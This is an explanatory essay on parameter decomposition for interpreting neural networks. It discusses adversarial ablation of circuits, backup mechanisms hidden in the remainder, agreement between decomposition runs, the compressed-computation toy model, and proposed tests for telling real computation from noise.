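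The restriction reflects how people might use a decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology could remove the subcomponents that matter only in texts about biology. That choice is very unlikely to match the random interference on a text about cooking. Even if it did, the edited model would misbehave only on that text. A systematic flaw would be much worse, because the edit could then change the model's behavior on many unrelated texts.

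However, the searches that reached 40.2 nats already shared masks across 128 texts of 512 tokens each. If interference in the model were as independent between texts as in the example, sharing masks should have made the search much weaker. This suggests that some of the damage is systematic, but it isn't proof. Interference in a real model is probably correlated between texts that contain the same common words, and a search could exploit that too. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs.

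They also concede that inactive circuits are "somewhat" involved in computing the output, but think this matters only when someone removes very particular sets of parts on very particular inputs. Leaving the inactive circuits out makes a description slightly unfaithful but much shorter, which they think is usually worthwhile. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

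Whether the circuits count as noise therefore depends partly on which removals we choose to consider. In the example, each circuit's contribution of 0.001 or −0.001 and the totals of 0.1 and 5 don't depend on that choice. An engineer who will only ever delete all 10,000 circuits together can ignore everything but the 0.1. Someone who plans to delete selected circuits has to consider how likely the selection is to favor one sign.

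Once that choice is made, measurement can settle the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest identifying which ablations people might realistically perform, and on which inputs, then checking that the decomposition withstands them. In some cases the choice makes no difference. An attention layer's key bias has no effect under any mask if the model doesn't use rotary encoding. At the other extreme, a part is clearly in use if removing it repeatedly damages the same kind of text. Most weights probably fall somewhere between. For these, Bushnaq and colleagues propose replacing the nearly all-or-nothing importance score with a scale, so readers could choose between a short, rough description and a longer, more exact one.

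### Circuits that pass only a lenient test

A test that is too lenient makes circuits look much smaller than they are. After the text "< u , v", VPD's model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and searched for the smallest set that would let the model make this prediction. In the lenient version of the search, the set only had to work with all the other subcomponents removed, but in the strict version it had to work while random and adversarial masks left some of them partly in place.

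The lenient search found a circuit of 14 parts, and the strict search found one of 158. The 14-part circuit predicts the bracket when everything else is removed, but it fails completely under adversarial masks.

The lenient test would have made layer 1's attention look irrelevant to a prediction that depends on it. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the circuit's layer 1 attention outputs at the position of "v" from the original model, the bracket's probability fell from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the 158-part circuit under adversarial masks gave almost the same result, 0.021. But when they removed them from the 158-part circuit with everything outside the circuit also removed, as in the lenient test, the probability stayed at about 1.000.

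For example, suppose ">" has a score of 5 and its only rival has a score of 4.8, which gives ">" a probability of 0.55. A part that adds 3 to the score of ">" is essential, because without it the probability falls to 0.06. Now suppose the lenient test has also removed the parts that support the rival, whose score drops to −2. The probability of ">" is then 0.999, and removing the same part only lowers it to 0.98.

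The same thing happened with pronouns. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost", and "his" a probability of 0.512 after "The prince lost". The table gives the probability of the right pronoun for three circuits under different treatments of everything outside them:

| Circuit | Rest removed | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her", 6 parts (lenient search) | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
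| "her", 150 parts (strict search) | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| "his", 160 parts (strict search) | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

Most of the values in the middle columns are far above the original model's. This is a warning sign, because a circuit that gives a prediction a higher probability than the whole model does probably lacks the parts that promote other words. Random masks did not reveal the problem. A search that used only random masks found a 14-part circuit for "her", and the probability it gave that word also fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

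Four of the small circuit's six parts carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female, and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also predicts "her" after "The lady lost", a prompt the search had not used. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they leave out most of what determines its probability in the full model.

The adversarial figures for single prompts need some caution, however, because the search can adjust its masks to one text, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider too strict elsewhere. Some of the 150 parts may be in the strict circuit only because they help it withstand the search. The fall from 0.547 to 0.015 is better evidence because it comes from ordinary ablation in the original model.

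### Backups hidden in the remainder

Adversarial ablation is too strict about scattered interference, and it can also completely miss a working part that serves as a backup. In the redundant pair min(1, a + b), VPD can mark path b as dead, and no search over b's mask would reveal the mistake.

This matters especially when a method decomposes only part of a network's behavior. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) introduces targeted decomposition, a method for finding only the mechanisms the network uses on a chosen set of inputs. It trains on the chosen inputs and on general text in parallel. Adversarial masks can remove Δ on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents have to reproduce the output without it, but Δ always stays fully in place on general text.

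The penalty on importance applies to both kinds of text but does not count Δ, so any mechanism the model uses only on general text ends up in Δ. In this method, the remainder holds most of what the model can do, and there is no reason to expect it to be noise.

Vigouroux and Sharkey used the method to extract the mechanisms that VPD's model uses for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition, using about 7% of the computation. A model built from these subcomponents alone had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 nats on CSS, but at least 2 nats on every other language they tested, where it tended to default to a single word, such as "the" in English and "count" in Python. The model therefore needed the remainder for those languages, although it could largely do without it on CSS.

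But a backup for a CSS mechanism would also end up in Δ, because the penalty favors explaining each output with as few subcomponents as possible. To look for such backups, Vigouroux and Sharkey removed each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a bare circuit without Δ or any inactive subcomponents. If a backup is among the missing parts, removing the subcomponent should do much more harm in the bare circuit than in the full model. They flagged a subcomponent if removing it raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 nats in the full model and by more than 0.2 nats in the bare circuit.

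The first trial of this test used a small network that had to copy a number from the start of its input. The network had two attention layers, and training randomly switched off either one 40% of the time, though never both at once. Each layer therefore learned to do the task without the other. The decomposition missed many of the attention subcomponents, and the test flagged many of the ones the decomposition did find as having a backup in Δ.

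In the CSS decomposition, the test gave preliminary signs that some redundant mechanisms were hidden in Δ. It found none for a narrower task, in which a larger, 12-layer model completes the lines "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with "np" and "pd". Redundant mechanisms may therefore be more of a problem for broad tasks, but two cases are too few to tell.

The test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents. The backup has to compensate almost completely, because otherwise removing the subcomponent disrupts the full model and the two measurements are no longer comparable. The test would therefore miss partial backups, like the heads that recover some of GPT-2's output, so finding no backups is weak evidence that the remainder contains none.

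There is better evidence that the subcomponents the method does find correspond to something in the model. In the 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to "numpy" and one specific to "pandas", and swapped the output directions within each pair. The edited model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not optimized the subcomponents for such swaps. But these were short memorized phrases, which are probably among the easiest things to edit.

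### Whether separate runs find the same parts

If a decomposition reveals a network's real mechanisms, repeating it from different random starting values should give similar subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by matching each subcomponent in one run with the most similar one in another. They then averaged the cosine similarities of the matched pairs, which measure how closely their directions align.

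| | Input direction | Output direction | Whole subcomponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained runs | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Untrained subcomponents | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. The last column is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions. Multiplying the averages gives 0.52 × 0.48 ≈ 0.25, close to the measured 0.28. A subcomponent with a similarity of 0.28 shares 0.28², or about 8%, of its squared size with its best match.

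However, two correct decompositions can disagree. Suppose a mechanism copies two numbers unchanged, so its matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). One run might split the matrix along the horizontal and vertical axes, and another along the two diagonals. Both pairs of subcomponents add up to the same matrix, but each direction has a similarity of 0.71 with its best match in the other run, and each whole subcomponent has a similarity of only 0.5.

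If this were the main reason for the disagreement, combining subcomponents into larger mechanisms before comparing the runs should make the similarity much higher. It rose only from 0.28 to 0.32. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because Bushnaq and colleagues had not carefully tuned the method that groups the subcomponents.

Vigouroux and Sharkey list other possible reasons. A run may not have finished converging, or its parts may reproduce the output without matching the model's real mechanisms. The query and key matrices may drift together, so that they still interact but use different directions from those in the original model. In their runs on the "np" and "pd" task in VPD's model, two decompositions agreed strongly overall but less well on the output directions in the query and key matrices.

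They also compared separate decompositions of two prompts with a joint decomposition of both. The joint decomposition had 77 subcomponents, 69 of which strongly matched a subcomponent from one of the separate decompositions. Yet the same two prompts activate 1,708 subcomponents in VPD's full decomposition. A targeted run can merge subcomponents that always act together on its few inputs, so the number of subcomponents depends on the choice of inputs even when repeated runs agree.

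Agreement between runs is evidence that the parts reflect the network and not just the random starting values of the decomposition. It doesn't show that the parts are complete, because every run has the same penalty on using more parts and could leave out the same backup. Low similarity between runs doesn't show that the unmatched parts are noise either. Bushnaq and colleagues consider it possible that a network has many equally faithful decompositions.

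The comparison between runs covered the subcomponents but not the weights each run left out. To judge the remainder, it would be more useful to know whether different runs discard the same weights. Researchers could check this by adding up all the live subcomponents in each matrix and comparing the totals between runs, because the total does not depend on how a run splits a mechanism.

### A toy model that relied on its noise

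Toy models are supposed to show whether a method can tell useful weights from interference, because researchers already know how the models work. But one standard example, the toy model of compressed computation, turned out to work differently than researchers thought. In this model, a network with 50 neurons appears to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each input. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The trained network has a lower error than the obvious solution, which is to compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest.

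Braun and colleagues introduced the model to test parameter decomposition, assuming that its neurons jointly computed many functions. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* attributes the advantage to noise instead. The network represents each input by a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and adds the input to the neurons' result before reading out the answer. Random directions in that space typically overlap by about 1/√1,000 ≈ 0.03, so each answer also includes about 3% of every other active input.

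This leakage acts as a mixing matrix that adds a second task, since the neurons can lower the error by cancelling the unwanted inputs. The network's advantage grew with the size of the mixing matrix and vanished when the matrix was removed. The directions its neurons use lie mostly in the 50-dimensional space where the mixing matrix has its largest eigenvalues. The network was using what looked like incidental noise.

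This weakens some of the evidence for parameter decomposition. Stochastic parameter decomposition finds 100 subcomponents in the matrix that leads into the neurons, one for each input. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested targeted decomposition on the same model and recovered exactly three subcomponents when they chose three of the inputs. Both results are correct, because the network does read 100 separate inputs, but they don't show that the methods can separate real computation from interference when neurons share many functions.

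Critics also object that identifying those inputs is too easy. The 100 input directions are independent, so a method can separate them exactly even though they overlap slightly. The harder question is how 50 neurons produce 100 outputs, but the decomposition doesn't split the matrix leading out of the neurons by function. The random directions are also fixed, whereas a language model can learn to arrange its features so that they interfere less.

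Defenders of the method reply that a single transformation may be the right description. Reading out each function separately from shared neurons can cause a lot of interference, so a trained network may work better with one transformation for all of them. They agree that the model is a worse test than they had hoped. The dispute therefore does not settle whether the method would succeed on a network that does compute in superposition.

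### Tests for the remainder

The most direct test is to remove the remainder alone and then together with each part that the decomposition keeps. Let L be the average loss on the inputs where a live subcomponent c is needed, and let R be everything the decomposition never marks as needed, meaning Δ and the dead subcomponents. The interaction between R and c is

(L without R and c) − (L without R) − (L without c) + (L of the full model).

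A clearly positive result would suggest that R contains a backup for c. In min(1, a + b), where a is the live part and b is in the remainder, the interaction in squared error is 1 when x is 1. Unlike the threshold test for backups, this measure could also detect partial compensation. For VPD's model, it would take about 20,000 evaluations, two for each live subcomponent. Researchers could then try removing pairs or larger groups along with R.

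Researchers also need a baseline for the damage from removing the remainder, R. They could subtract from each weight matrix a random matrix with the same singular values as R. If removing R did much more harm than the random subtraction, R would contain something the model uses. If it did much less, R would lie mostly in directions that have little effect on the model's output.

As with pruning, an average can hide damage on rare inputs. The average rise of about 0.01 nats from dropping Δ could come from a rise of 1 nat at one position in 100 and no change at the others, so researchers should also check the largest changes and test on unusual texts.

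Tests should also include inputs on which the model's two leading answers are nearly tied. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, argue that average accuracy can hide changes on such inputs, and they search for these inputs when judging whether a classifier can be split into smaller ones. Language classifiers largely kept their original answers near these ties, while image classifiers often did not. Small changes can easily flip such answers, so these tests also need the random matrix as a control.

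Repeating the decomposition could expose backup paths that a single run misses. If a network computes min(1, a + b), one run might keep a and discard b, while another does the reverse. The network would pass the test after either removal but fail if both paths were removed. Researchers could therefore remove everything that at least one run discards. If the model still worked, they would have much better reason to call those weights noise than a single run can give.

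None of these tests shows whether a method can recognize noise that is known to be there. To test that, researchers need to plant the noise themselves. They could add weights that respond only to an input direction that never occurs, weights that cause slight interference between unrelated features, and a second copy of a working mechanism. A good method should put the first set of weights in the remainder, measure how much harm the interference does, and identify the copy as a backup. Targeted decomposition has already failed a test of the last kind, on the number-copying network.

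A modified version of the compressed-computation model could provide a test with interference. It has no mixing matrix, and its training penalizes the fourth power of each error instead of the square. With these changes, its 50 neurons do share the work of all 100 functions. Each function uses five to seven neurons, and researchers understand most of how the network decodes the results.

The planted noise should go in after training. A network that trains with noise in place may learn to depend on it, as the original compressed-computation model did, and removing the noise would then make the network perform worse.
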